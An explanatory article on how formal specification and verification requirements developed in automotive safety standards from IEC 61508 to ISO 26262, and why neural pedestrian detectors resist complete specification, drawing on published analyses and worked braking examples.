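# How formal-methods requirements entered automotive AI regulation and standards

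## How car safety rules work and what formal methods are

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what software must do and proving that it does it. Car safety standards inherited them from older industrial standards when car software was ordinary program code. Carmakers now also use neural components, which are trained neural networks that form part of a vehicle's software, such as a pedestrian detector. Such a component isn't programmed line by line, and nobody can write down in full what it must do. The history of how standards bodies, researchers and regulators responded runs from IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard of the late 1990s, to the UN rules on driverless vehicles of June 2026.

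### Standards, specifications and regulations

A standard is a document that a company may choose to follow. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the ones that matter most here. Its technical committees write drafts, which become International Standards if at least 75% of the member bodies that vote approve them, according to the foreword of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). This is the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics and software. The 2018 edition is still current, but ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists it as due for revision, with a new draft in preparation.

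A publicly available specification (PAS) is quicker to produce than an International Standard. ISO issues one when a market urgently needs it, based on agreement within a working group or an outside organisation. Within six years, ISO must turn it into an International Standard or withdraw it. A PAS has no more legal force than a standard. ISO's standards are voluntary, while legislation is mandatory and takes precedence (ISO, 2019).

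A regulation is law, and it can refer to a standard. The glossary *References to standards in regulations*, from the Croatian standards institute HZN, distinguishes an exclusive reference, which makes following the standard the only way to comply, from an indicative reference, which makes it one way among others. Contracts can also require a standard. ISO 26262 is not law, but according to the software company itemis, carmakers treat it as the state of the art and write it into their contracts. A supplier of brake controllers may therefore have little choice but to follow it.

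Regulations also take effect differently in Europe and the United States. Under the European system, called type approval, an authority checks a vehicle design against the rules before the maker may sell it. American makers certify their own vehicles and need no authority's approval, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), checks vehicles afterwards. According to its *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016), the law requires makers to take "reasonable care" in certifying, and the agency buys more than 100 vehicles a year and runs more than 500 tests on them. It can also order a recall, including for a safety defect in a car that meets every applicable standard. The test procedures printed in the American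 rules are for the agency's own use, and makers need not design cars so that the agency can run them, as NHTSA (2020) made clear.

Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent, falls under both systems. In the EU, UN Regulation 152 has covered collisions with other vehicles for all new cars and vans since July 2024, and ETSC gives July 2026 as the date for pedestrians and cyclists. In the US, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 is binding law, despite its name. It is stricter than the European rule and takes effect later. Large makers have until September 2029 to comply, and on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed extending that deadline to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the reason is that current systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed and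 in low light.

The American rule sets what the car must achieve in a series of test scenarios at rising speeds. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers how the maker should develop software that achieves it.

### From a hazard to a safety case

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, and it defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk". Safety measures always leave some residual risk, which the maker must reduce to an acceptable level. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that the standard prescribes how rigorously engineers must develop software, rather than measuring how often the software fails. The principle is that enough rigour will make failures acceptably rare.

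The rigour required depends on the hazard. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) publicly documents the whole process for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. When radar detects an object ahead, the software calculates the time to collision. If that time is short, a neural component looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. Another component rejects images unlike the training data, to keep the system from braking for false detections. If a pedestrian detection passes this check, the car brakes with full force.

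The engineers started with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, a structured search for ways the system could hurt someone. They found that SMIRK might miss a pedestrian or might brake for nothing, which they call ghost braking. Under ISO 26262, an engineer rates each hazard on three scales. Severity is how bad the injuries would be. Exposure concerns whether the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, as Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* explains. Controllability is the ability of the people involved to react in time to avoid the harm.

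Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian very high in severity but also high in controllability, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking slightly lower in severity, although it can kill, and very low in controllability, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. A less severe failure can therefore require stricter development if the driver has less control over it.

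The three ratings together determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Hazards below A are classed as QM, for quality management, and need no special safety measures. Engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard, such as "the car shall not brake hard without cause". The goal and every requirement derived from it take on the hazard's ASIL. Tables in the standard list the methods it recommends at each level. For handling software errors, for example, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, in which a system falls back to a reduced function, at ASIL C, and independent parallel redundancy as well at ASIL D (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*).

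The development process follows the V model, named for the shape of its diagram. Going down the left arm, engineers refine the safety goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, then hardware and software requirements, and finally a design and code. At each step they verify the new description against the one above it. Going up the right arm, they test the pieces, then the pieces joined together, then the whole, each against the specification at the same level on the left. This presumes that every level has a specification. For ghost braking, the code that calculates time to collision would have its own written specification and tests, and a reviewer could trace any line of it back to the safety goal of not braking without cause.

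The final document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Salay and Czarnecki, a safety case under ISO 26262 contains the hazards, the safety goals, how detailed requirements were derived from those goals, and the results of verification and testing. It must also argue that the list of hazards and requirements is complete enough, which is a matter of judgement that testing can't settle.

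A safety case can be bulky even for a modest system. SMIRK's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case for its neural component alone draws on 34 documents, data sets and other items.

### Three senses of "formal"

Safety standards use the word "formal" of notations, of specifications and of verification, and readers often run these together. Take a simple braking rule, stated in words:

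*If an obstacle is within the stopping distance, command braking within 0.2 seconds.*

An engineer could build from this sentence, but two engineers might interpret it differently. It doesn't specify whether the stopping distance includes the distance the car covers during the 0.2 seconds, or whether the road is wet or dry.

A formal notation is a language with fixed rules for which expressions are well formed (its syntax) and a fixed meaning for each of those expressions. Examples include predicate logic and some languages for describing state machines. A semi-formal notation, such as many kinds of engineering diagram, has a fixed syntax but an incompletely defined meaning, so two readers can agree that a diagram is drawn correctly and still disagree about what it implies. A description in a formal notation does not necessarily state a requirement. For example, a designer can use one to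 describe a brake controller with modes for "monitoring" and "braking" without writing down what the controller must achieve.

A formal specification is a requirement written in mathematics or logic, so that any behaviour either meets it or does not. For the braking rule, let d(t) be the distance in metres to the nearest stationary obstacle in the car's path at time t, let v(t) be the car's speed in metres per second, and let B(t) mean that the software is commanding the brakes. The stopping distance needs a formula:

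s(v) = 0.2v + v² / 2a

The first term is the distance the car covers before the command, and the second is the braking distance at a constant deceleration a. With a at 8 m/s², a reasonable figure for a dry road, s comes to about 15 metres at 50 km/h and 27.5 metres at 70 km/h. The rule then reads:

∀t [ d(t) ≤ s(v(t)) → ∃t′ ( t ≤ t′ ≤ t + 0.2 ∧ B(t′) ) ]

In words, if the obstacle is within the stopping distance at any moment t, the software commands braking at some moment t′ no more than 0.2 seconds later. The questions about delay and road surface now have answers that anyone can inspect and dispute.

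Those answers may still be wrong. On ice the deceleration would be far below 8 m/s². Worse, a car that brakes all the time satisfies the formula. The formula needs a second rule requiring that the software brake *only* if there is an obstacle within the stopping distance, and SMIRK's top-level requirement does contain the phrase "if and only if". A specification like the formula above, which specifies some properties of a component but not everything it must do, is called a partial specification.

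Formal verification means proving that a system meets a formal specification for every input in a stated range. Suppose the braking software runs once every 10 milliseconds, so 0.2 seconds is 20 cycles. The proof must then show that whenever the distance is at most s(speed) in cycle k, the code sets the variable *brake* to true in some cycle from k to k + 20. This must hold for every possible sequence of readings with speeds from 0 to 70 m/s and distances from 0 to 200 metres. A tool called a model checker can attempt the proof by exploring every state the program can reach. It ends with a proof or a sequence of readings that breaks the rule, unless it runs out of time or memory first.

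Suppose the programmer stored speed in tenths of a metre per second and its square in a signed 16-bit variable, which can hold values up to 32,767. At 18.1 m/s, stored as 181, the square is 32,761, which fits. At 18.2 m/s, about 65 km/h, the square wraps round to a negative value, the calculated stopping distance falls below zero, and the car does not brake. Tests at 30, 50 and 60 km/h would all pass, but the model checker would return a speed at which the car fails to brake.

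Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Formal verification for functional safety* notes that when formal verification succeeds, it yields a definitive statement that goes far beyond a successful run of tests. It also takes considerable effort, because engineers have to formalise the requirements and build a model of the system. *Applicability of Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Systems* (Elshuber, Popat and colleagues, 2015) observes that in car software the number of states to explore can grow beyond what a computer can handle. The proof also covers only the number stored as *distance*, so if the radar reports 60 metres when the true figure is 20, the car crashes even though the proof holds.

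A team can also write a formal specification and then only test against it, without attempting a proof. This still has some value, because the specification gives each test an unambiguous pass criterion. A proof is impossible without a formal specification, which defines what is to be proved.

### Where formalisation stops

Now take the requirement "detect every pedestrian". It is easy enough to write something that looks like the braking rule. Let I be a camera image and F the neural component:

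∀I [ Pedestrian(I) → F(I) = yes ]

The notation is formal, but the term *Pedestrian* is hard to define. In the braking rule, d and v are quantities with units, and s is a formula. To define *Pedestrian*, somebody has to specify which arrangements of pixels count as one, and an image from SMIRK's camera has 360,960 pixels.

Salay and Czarnecki show how hard it is to specify what a pedestrian is. One could define a pedestrian as an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. Anything that fits this definition is very probably a pedestrian, but the definition excludes a person in a wheelchair and someone whose head is hidden behind a van. It also relies on *leg*, *arm* and *head*, which are as hard to define in pixels as *pedestrian*. They call this the grounding problem. A looser rule, that anything over eight feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian,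 works better as a partial specification. It can catch some false alarms, but it leaves nearly all of the detector's task unspecified.

They contrast this with "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which engineers can specify precisely and program by conventional means, using radar or laser sensors. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, they suggest using this stricter requirement wherever the car only needs to avoid people. The substitution works less well for emergency braking. In SMIRK, braking for an animal or a traffic cone counts as ghost braking, because other systems in the car are responsible for such objects. Replacing "pedestrian" with "obstacle" would give SMIRK a requirement that engineers can formalise, but it would break the "only if" half of SMIRK's own rule.

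So Borg and colleagues set numerical requirements instead. The neural component has to act when the time to collision is under four seconds, which at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h means about 78 metres from a stationary person. It must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. They also limited "pedestrian" to people who are upright, so people sitting or lying on the road are outside SMIRK's design.

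These requirements are precise and testable. A single reading that breaks the braking rule proves the software wrong, but a single missed pedestrian doesn't prove that a detector fails its requirement, because it is allowed to miss 7%. The measured miss rate also depends on which images the testers collected. A detector that missed everyone carrying an umbrella could still meet the 7% limit if umbrellas were rare enough in the test set.

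ISO 26262 calls for a specification on the left arm of the V model to verify against, but a neural component has no complete specification. Published analyses of the standard had identified this gap by the late 2010s. Banning such components would have made it harder to require emergency braking for pedestrians, which regulators were preparing to do, because the system has to recognise pedestrians. Regulators therefore had to decide what to require of a component without a complete specification, and how much of the old requirement for formal specification and proof to keep for the parts of the car that can still meet it.

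## Formal methods in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, 1998–2018

In November 1994, before carmakers had a safety standard for software, a consortium of British automotive companies called the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) published its *Development Guidelines for Vehicle Based Software*. The guidelines recommended static analysis, which examines a program without running it. MISRA considered static analysis effective for showing that a program is well structured, and somewhat helpful for checking the program against its specification. It also advised developers to consider using only part of a programming language, to make programs clearer and easier to analyse.

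Four years later, MISRA's *Guidelines For The Use Of The C Language In Vehicle Based Software* (1998) set out such a restriction for C, with rules for a subset of the language and a warning that following them does not by itself ensure error-free software. The 1994 guidelines meanwhile spread beyond Britain. Ward and Kendall's *Automotive Software Engineering Using the MISRA Guidelines* (2000) described how a British carmaker applied them when it bought an electronic system from an American supplier. ISO adopted the 1994 guidelines, with some modifications, as the technical report *Road vehicles — Development guidelines for vehicle based software* (2000).

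### The ratings in IEC 61508

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, published the software part of IEC 61508 on 15 December 1998 (IEC, 1998). A second edition replaced it in 2010.

The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 for the least demanding to 4 for the most. For each level it rates the techniques a developer might use. A technique can be highly recommended (HR), recommended (R) or positively not recommended (NR), or it can have no rating either way (–). These are the relevant ratings in the draft by IEC (1997), dated a year before publication:

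| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-formal methods, for requirements and architecture | R | R | HR | HR |
| Semi-formal methods, for detailed design | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Formal methods, for requirements, architecture and detailed design | – | R | R | HR |
| Formal proof, for verification | – | R | R | HR |
| Artificial intelligence, for fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |

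The formal methods listed in IEC 61508 include Z and VDM, which are languages for specifying software, and temporal logic, which can express timing rules such as "command braking within 0.2 seconds".

In IEC 61508, "highly recommended" is close to an obligation. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique must explain why during safety planning and agree the reasons with the assessor, who judges whether the system is safe enough. But the standard groups some techniques as alternatives, and a developer needs only one from each group. For writing requirements, it groups formal methods with semi-formal ones such as state diagrams. Both are highly recommended at SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, so even there a developer can use state diagrams instead of a formal specification.

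For architecture and detailed design, IEC highly recommends an even easier alternative, "structured methods", at all four levels. IEC (2000), a companion volume on the techniques, calls them "thought tools" for dividing a problem into manageable stages and describes them as simple and intuitive. Their notations tend to be precise about data flows but more informal about what the software does with the data.

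The verification table in IEC 61508 lists no alternative to formal proof, so at SIL 4 a developer must either prove something about the software or agree with the assessor on a reason not to. This is closer to requiring a proof than ISO 26262 ever came. But IEC 61508 still treats a proof as one kind of evidence to combine with tests, and makes testing the main method for validating finished software.

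These ratings are of doubtful use to an assessor. Ladkin, in *The Use of Formal Methods*, points out that "formal methods" covers a whole class of techniques, and that the standard does not specify which of them a developer should use. He imagines an experienced engineer who writes the requirements and the design in formal logic and proves that the design meets the requirements. Most people would agree that the engineer has used formal methods. If a summer intern did the same work to learn how the tool operates, the company could also claim to have used formal methods, but an assessor would have less reason to trust the result.

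Even with the engineer's proof, the requirements may have missed a dangerous situation, the programmers may have implemented the design badly, or somebody may have changed the design afterwards. Ladkin and a group of other software engineers listed 26 tasks for which mathematical methods were mature enough for industrial use, from analysing a formal requirements specification to calculating the longest time a program can take to run. An assessor could then ask more specifically whether the developer had done each task. IEC later issued its own guidance on this point, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), which tabulates specific techniques and the properties each can establish.

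### The entry on artificial intelligence

IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence - fault correction" in its table on software architecture, among techniques for coping with faults in a running system, such as error-correcting codes. It gives the technique no rating at SIL 1 and advises against it at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Dynamic reconfiguration, which lets a system rearrange its own parts while it runs, has the same ratings. People sometimes cite the standard as advising against AI in general, but the AI entry covers only fault correction.

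Read literally, the entry does not cover a pedestrian detector, because a detector does not correct faults. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker, reads the entry more broadly, as advice against using AI at any level above SIL 1. The post confirms that the 2010 edition kept the entry at the same levels. It gives complexity as a main objection to AI and says non-determinism is hard to accept in safety work. It also quotes the 2010 edition's statement that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way".

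On either reading, a developer may still use a technique that IEC 61508 does not recommend, after giving the reasons in the safety plan and agreeing on them with the assessor. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique must follow the same procedure.

### What ISO 26262 asks of a developer

ISO (2011) published the first edition of ISO 26262's software part in November 2011, and the second followed in December 2018. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 software methods in the first edition, each with a rating for each ASIL. A method can be highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or without a recommendation for or against (o). ISO has no equivalent of IEC's "not recommended". In the second edition, ISO rates notations and verification methods as follows:

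| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Informal notation | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Semi-formal notation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal notation | + | + | + | + |
| Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |

The ratings for notations and for formal verification apply to both the architecture and individual software units, the smallest pieces that engineers design separately. Semi-formal verification is rated only for units. It checks software against a semi-formal description, for example by running tests generated from a state diagram.

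As the risk rises, the recommendation in ISO 26262 shifts from informal to semi-formal notation, but formal notation keeps the same middling rating at every risk level. The standard's examples of semi-formal notation are pseudocode, the diagram languages UML and SysML, and Simulink and Stateflow, two commercial tools in which engineers draw a control system as connected blocks or states.

The numbering of an ISO 26262 table determines what its ratings require of a developer. If the entries run 1, 2, 3, every recommended and highly recommended method applies, and a developer who replaces one must explain why the replacement meets the requirement. If they run 1a, 1b, 1c, the methods are alternatives. The developer must choose an appropriate combination, which may include methods not in the table, should prefer higher-rated methods, and must justify the choice.

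ISO 26262 gives every entry for notation and verification a letter, which means developers can choose among the listed methods. If it had given formal verification a number instead, a developer at ASIL C or D would have had to carry out a proof or justify leaving it out. For verifying a software unit at ASIL D, the standard lists fourteen methods and highly recommends ten, including inspection, static code analysis and tests based on the requirements. It recommends three less strongly: formal verification, abstract interpretation and pair programming, in which two people write code together. It makes no recommendation on the last method, an informal walk-through.

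A supplier developing braking software at ASIL D could draw the braking logic in Stateflow, inspect the design, run static code analysis, test the code against each requirement and inject faults to see how the software reacts. It would then write a rationale for why this combination gives enough evidence. ISO states that a rationale based on the listed methods is sufficient, so the supplier does not have to explain why it attempted no proof. A second supplier could prove the braking rule with a model checker and argue that it therefore needs fewer tests. Its approach would be harder to justify, because it favors a lower-rated method over a higher-rated one.

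An assessor decides whether either rationale is good enough. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, ZVEI, says that there is no established qualification for assessors and that the industry relies on their experience and reputation. Contracts call for compliance, and the guideline also gives a legal reason to take the recommendations seriously. Under German product liability law, a carmaker must compensate for damage if it cannot prove that it developed the product with state-of-the-art techniques, and ZVEI treats full compliance with ISO 26262 as the usual minimum for proving this.

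ISO 26262 requires software verification, but it has never required a proof of correctness or a formal specification. In both editions, the strongest rating for any method is "highly recommended", and the second edition rates formal verification lower than that. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft ISO/IEC specification on verifying AI systems, accurately describes ISO 26262 as one of the standards that "recommend" formal methods for certain safety-critical systems. ISO 26262 does require a description, in some notation, against which engineers can verify the software.

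Whether this relaxed the older standard depends on which SIL is matched to ASIL D. ISO 26262's rating of formal proof at ASIL D is clearly weaker than IEC 61508's at SIL 4, where proof is highly recommended. But it is the same as the rating at SIL 3, where IEC 61508 only recommends proof, and if that is the right match, the difference is that ISO 26262 has no level at which a proof is expected.

### Where engineers did use proof

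Evidence that formal verification was used comes mainly from individual companies and tool vendors. It shows where the method was practical but gives little indication of how common it was in production cars.

The most accessible form is static analysis by abstract interpretation. The tool follows the program without running it and tracks the range of values each variable could have. In the braking program that squared its speed in a 16-bit variable, the stored speed lies between 0 and 700, so the tool calculates that the square can reach 490,000 and reports a possible overflow. If the programmer switches to a 32-bit variable, which holds more than two billion, the tool proves that this calculation cannot overflow at any speed in the range.

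Abstract interpretation can produce false alarms. If a program subtracts a variable from an exact copy of itself, the answer is always zero. But a tool that tracks only the range of each value, say 0 to 700, has to allow for any result from −700 to 700, and may warn of an error that cannot happen. An engineer then has to examine the warning. At every ASIL, ISO 26262 recommends abstract interpretation and highly recommends simpler static code analysis, such as searching the code for known faulty patterns.

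Abstract interpretation requires little of the developer, because nobody has to specify what the software is meant to do. The rule that a number must fit into its variable comes from the programming language. A proof that no number overflows its variable therefore does not establish that the car will brake, because a program that never commands braking can also be free of overflows.

To prove that the car brakes when it should, a team has to formalise the braking rule. The company Zenseact took a step towards this in 2018 when, according to Just Auto's *Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL)*, it compared several formal methods and chose SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada. A SPARK programmer can attach a condition to a piece of code, for example that *brake* is true exactly when the obstacle is within the stopping distance. The SPARK tool then tries to prove that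 the code meets the condition for all permitted inputs.

The alternatives Zenseact considered included TLA+ and Alloy, which check a model of a design. A SPARK proof applies to the program that engineers will compile for the car, which leaves fewer steps at which an error could enter after the proof. The Just Auto article is promotional and describes one company, so it is not evidence of a trend, but it does show that a mere recommendation can have an effect. The person it quotes from Zenseact says the company carried out the search because it needed to satisfy ISO 26262's recommendations for ASIL C and D.

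Ladkin also lists model checking of requirements and designs as an industrially mature method. Ladkin judged maturity by whether the tools were ready for routine work, not by counting the carmakers that used them.

The case for formal analysis was stronger in hardware. A chip can develop a random fault, such as a wire that stays at 1 whatever the circuit does. Chipmakers add safety mechanisms to catch such faults, such as a second processor that repeats the calculation and compares the results. In *Automated Safety Verification for Automotive Microcontrollers*, Busch, of the chipmaker Infineon, writes that a high percentage of the faults that could violate a safety goal must be "provably detectable", and that the percentage depends on the integrity level. Chipmakers therefore need a figure for this percentage, which formal analysis can improve.

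Suppose a chip has 1,000 equally likely possible faults. Engineers simulate each of them, and the safety mechanism catches 900. The other 100 have no visible effect in the simulation. They may be harmless, or the engineers may not have tried the inputs that would make them dangerous. If the engineers have to count all 100 as dangerous, coverage is only 90%. A formal tool can compare the faulty circuit with the healthy one for every possible input. If it proves that 80 of the 100 can never change a safety-related output, those 80 no longer count as dangerous and coverage rises to 98%.

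Siemens' *How formal reduces fault analysis for ISO 26262* argues for the company's own tools on the grounds that formal analysis determines whether a fault is safe, whereas with simulation an engineer never knows whether the inputs were sufficient. The argument is sound whenever the tool completes its analysis. But the paper presents formal analysis as an improvement on a figure that engineers can also obtain by simulation, so "provably" does not commit a chipmaker to formal proof.

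Engineers don't have to write a specification here either, because the fault-free circuit defines what the faulty circuit should do. There is no such existing reference for proofs about what a car's software must achieve.

### Cost and trust in tools

Ladkin mentions the effort and computational limits that come with any formal verification. He also mentions that many methods work well in research projects but do not carry over easily into everyday engineering, and he left those methods off his list.

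The tables in ISO 26262 further weaken the business case for formal verification. A supplier who proves a property still has to verify everything the proof does not cover, and may have to persuade an assessor that the proof can replace a more highly rated method. A footnote eases this burden somewhat by allowing control flow and data flow analysis, both highly recommended at ASIL C and D, to form part of a formal verification or a static analysis. One good tool can therefore produce evidence for several table entries.

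Engineers also need evidence that they can rely on the tool itself in safety work, and the process of providing it is called tool qualification. If a model checker wrongly reports a proof, a dangerous error may stay in the program, and nobody will look for it. The 1997 IEC draft already required developers to show that their validation tools were suitable. Under the ISO 26262 clause on software tools, a developer evaluates how much depends on a tool and qualifies it where necessary. A team that still runs its full set of tests after the proof needs less confidence in the tool, because the tests might catch the tool's mistake, but the proof then saves the team no testing.

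Model-based development adds a code generator to the tools that engineers must trust. Many teams model their software in a tool such as Simulink and generate C code from the model. ISO 26262 allows them to verify the model instead of the code, provided the generator preserves the properties they verified. A proof about the model therefore depends on the generator and on the compiler that turns the C into processor instructions. Ladkin names errors in both as reasons why a correct proof may not hold for the program in the car.

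### The 2018 edition and machine learning

The second edition extended ISO 26262 to trucks, buses and motorcycles, and added guidance on semiconductors, model-based development and software tools. It also put the methods for verifying and testing software units in a single list of fourteen. Salay and Czarnecki counted eight methods for verification and five for testing in the first edition.

ISO also wrote more detailed objectives for each stage of development and directed project reviews towards them, a change that may matter more. ZVEI tells developers that assessors judge a project mainly by these objectives, and that meeting the individual requirements indicates that the project has achieved them. For software unit verification, the objectives include evidence that a unit does what its requirements and design call for and contains no undesired functions. The emphasis on objectives gives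 developers more room to justify an unusual method by what it established, but it helps less if they have no complete description of what the unit should do.

ISO's list of the main changes does not include machine learning. The tables on coding, design and unit verification contain no method for choosing training data or checking a trained network. Both editions also exclude a system's nominal performance, meaning how well it works when nothing has malfunctioned.

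Shortly before the second edition of ISO 26262 came out, an engineer writing in an Analog Devices post reported finding no mention of AI in the standard. The engineer reasoned that, in theory, carmakers should then fall back on IEC 61508, which advises against AI above SIL 1. Yet AI already appeared to be widely used in new automotive technology. The engineer wondered whether carmakers were using it only for driver assistance, or whether a new standard on the safety of the intended functionality would cover it.

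## Why learned perception did not fit ISO 26262, 2012–2018

In 2012, a year after ISO published the first edition and years before the second, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues argued in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* that the standard gave no help with systems that have to interpret traffic. They worked for TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, and Bosch, a large supplier of car electronics.

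### Where the V model breaks

Their argument concerns the steps down the left arm of the V, where engineers need some knowledge of the world to turn each requirement into a more technical one. For an airbag, engineers have to turn "open in an accident" into something a sensor can measure, usually acceleration above a threshold.

That choice can be wrong. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, in which a pothole jolted a car as hard as a crash would. The airbag opened and caused an accident, although no software error contributed to it. But the threshold rule is at least complete. It gives an output for every possible acceleration, so engineers can verify the code against it and study in advance where it might fail.

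Nobody has such a rule for recognising objects in a camera image. Engineers collect examples, perhaps thousands of hours of driving, label them, and adjust a general-purpose model such as a neural network until it reproduces the labels. The examples don't specify how the model should treat any other image. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a straight line fitted to a few points on a sine wave. The line passes close to those points, but no slope would make it match the wave everywhere else.

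Learned perception leaves a gap between the safety goal and the software, and the usual checks do not detect it. A team can test that every artificial neuron computes correctly, and reach full code coverage, without finding out whether the network recognises pedestrians. Training does not close the gap, because it only fits the network to the training examples.

### Complete and partial specification

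In 2017, Salay and colleagues wrote that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable" because a car has to recognise human categories such as "pedestrian". They credited the point to the 2012 paper, but Spanfelner and colleagues had claimed only that nobody can describe all existing objects and their classes. For the stronger claim, Salay and colleagues rely on psychological research suggesting that rules can only partly define such categories and that people also need examples. This evidence about how people sort things makes a complete definition of a pedestrian unlikely, but it does not prove that one is impossible.

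Even the stronger claim rules out only a complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki define the difference by writing a specification as a precondition and a postcondition on the network F:

∀I [ pre(I) → post(I, F(I)) ]

For every image I that meets the precondition, the image and the network's answer must together meet the postcondition. The specification is complete if it allows exactly one answer for each such image, and partial if it allows more than one for some of them. The rule that nothing over eight feet tall is a pedestrian is partial, but it has an advantage over a training set because it applies to an unlimited number of images. Spanfelner and colleagues instead use "partial specification" for the sample data, which specifies the answer only for the images it contains.

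Engineers can write "identify pedestrians" as a top-level requirement and trace it to a hazard, and they can state precisely what data to collect. They need to specify only what affects safety. If a network draws a box around each object and labels it, but the car's safety depends only on the boxes, the labels do not need to be specified as rigorously.

### Counting the methods that still apply

To find out how much of ISO 26262 a developer could still use, Salay and colleagues went through the software part of the first edition. They counted 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual software units. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside a unit, and sorted the 34 into three groups:

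| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Applicable as it stands | Testing boundary values; injecting faults, for instance by breaking connections in the network |
| Applicable if adapted | A walk-through, since nobody can read a network as they read code |
| Not applicable | A rule against using one variable name for several purposes |

Salay and colleagues judged that about 40% of the techniques did not apply to neural components. They published their data, but the count rests on their own judgement, and it doesn't mean that a neural component is 60% compliant. Some of the lost techniques prevent mistakes that only a programmer can make, such as mixing up variable names, so losing them matters little. It is more worrying that the highly recommended techniques that still applied were mostly ones for the lower ASILs. Salay and colleagues suggested that ISO should require techniques by their purpose,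 such as making software easier to understand, so that developers could look for an equivalent that suits a network.

A year later, Salay and Czarnecki looked specifically at verification and testing. Their list had grown to 83 methods, probably because it now included eight coding guidelines. They examined two obstacles, the lack of a specification and the difficulty of interpreting a trained network, and calculated a score for each ASIL a:

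S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over all the methods m of one type, either verification or testing. R is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that ASIL and 1 if it recommends it. C is 1 if engineers can still use the method and 0 if they cannot. Suppose there were three methods, two highly recommended and one recommended. If engineers lost one of the highly recommended ones, the score would be (2 + 1) / (2 + 2 + 1), or 0.6. These are the averages over the four ASILs, which differ very little from one another:

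| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the software | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Software that people can't interpret is a much bigger problem for verification than for testing. Verification includes inspections and walk-throughs, in which people have to follow the software's logic. Testing is hardly affected, because a tester needs to know the right answer but not how the software reaches it.

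A pedestrian detector faces both obstacles, and Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that case. If a method is usable only when neither obstacle rules it out, their figures imply that at most 0.26 of the weighted verification methods would remain, and possibly none. Between 0.49 and 0.52 of the weighted testing methods would remain, because the difficulty of interpretation removes at most another 0.03.

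The scores measure how much of the standard's advice a developer can still follow, not how many faults each method finds or how safe the finished car is. Giving "highly recommended" twice the weight of "recommended" is a convention. Because ISO 26262 offers many of these methods as alternatives, a developer who cannot use half of them may still be able to justify a combination of the rest.

Salay and Czarnecki may also underestimate formal proof in their verification score. They argue that people need to understand the software to interpret the results of formal verification. But tools already existed that could check some properties of neural networks that people could not understand, and their report cites one.

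### Partial specifications and data requirements

As a remedy, Salay and Czarnecki proposed a decision gate at the start of development. If engineers can specify a safety requirement completely, they must implement it with conventional code. If they cannot, they may use machine learning, but they must write the strongest partial specification they can, along with requirements for the data.

A simple filter can apply the height limit to the network's output. Salay and colleagues had set that limit at nine feet in 2017. Developers can also build the limit into training or check the trained network against it. But an adult with a child on their shoulders may stand more than eight feet tall, and the filter would then discard a correct detection. The filter also needs a height in feet, so the system must first estimate how far away the object is.

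Another kind of partial specification is an invariant, a change to the image that should not change the answer:

∀I [ F(g(I)) = F(I) ]

Here g might shift the image one pixel to the right or add falling snow. Invariants let engineers create new test images without new labelling, because a pedestrian label on a clear image still holds after a program adds snow. However, a detector that always outputs "no" satisfies every invariant, just as a car that brakes all the time satisfies the one-sided braking rule. The pixel-shift invariant also fails if engineers repeat the shift until the pedestrian leaves the picture.

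Salay and Czarnecki borrow a method from software testing for their data requirements. Engineers divide the possible inputs into classes that should produce similar behaviour, then require examples from combinations of these classes. Three levels of light, four kinds of weather and five postures would give 60 combinations, with more examples for the riskier ones. This would reveal that a detector misses people with umbrellas only if the engineers had included umbrellas as a class.

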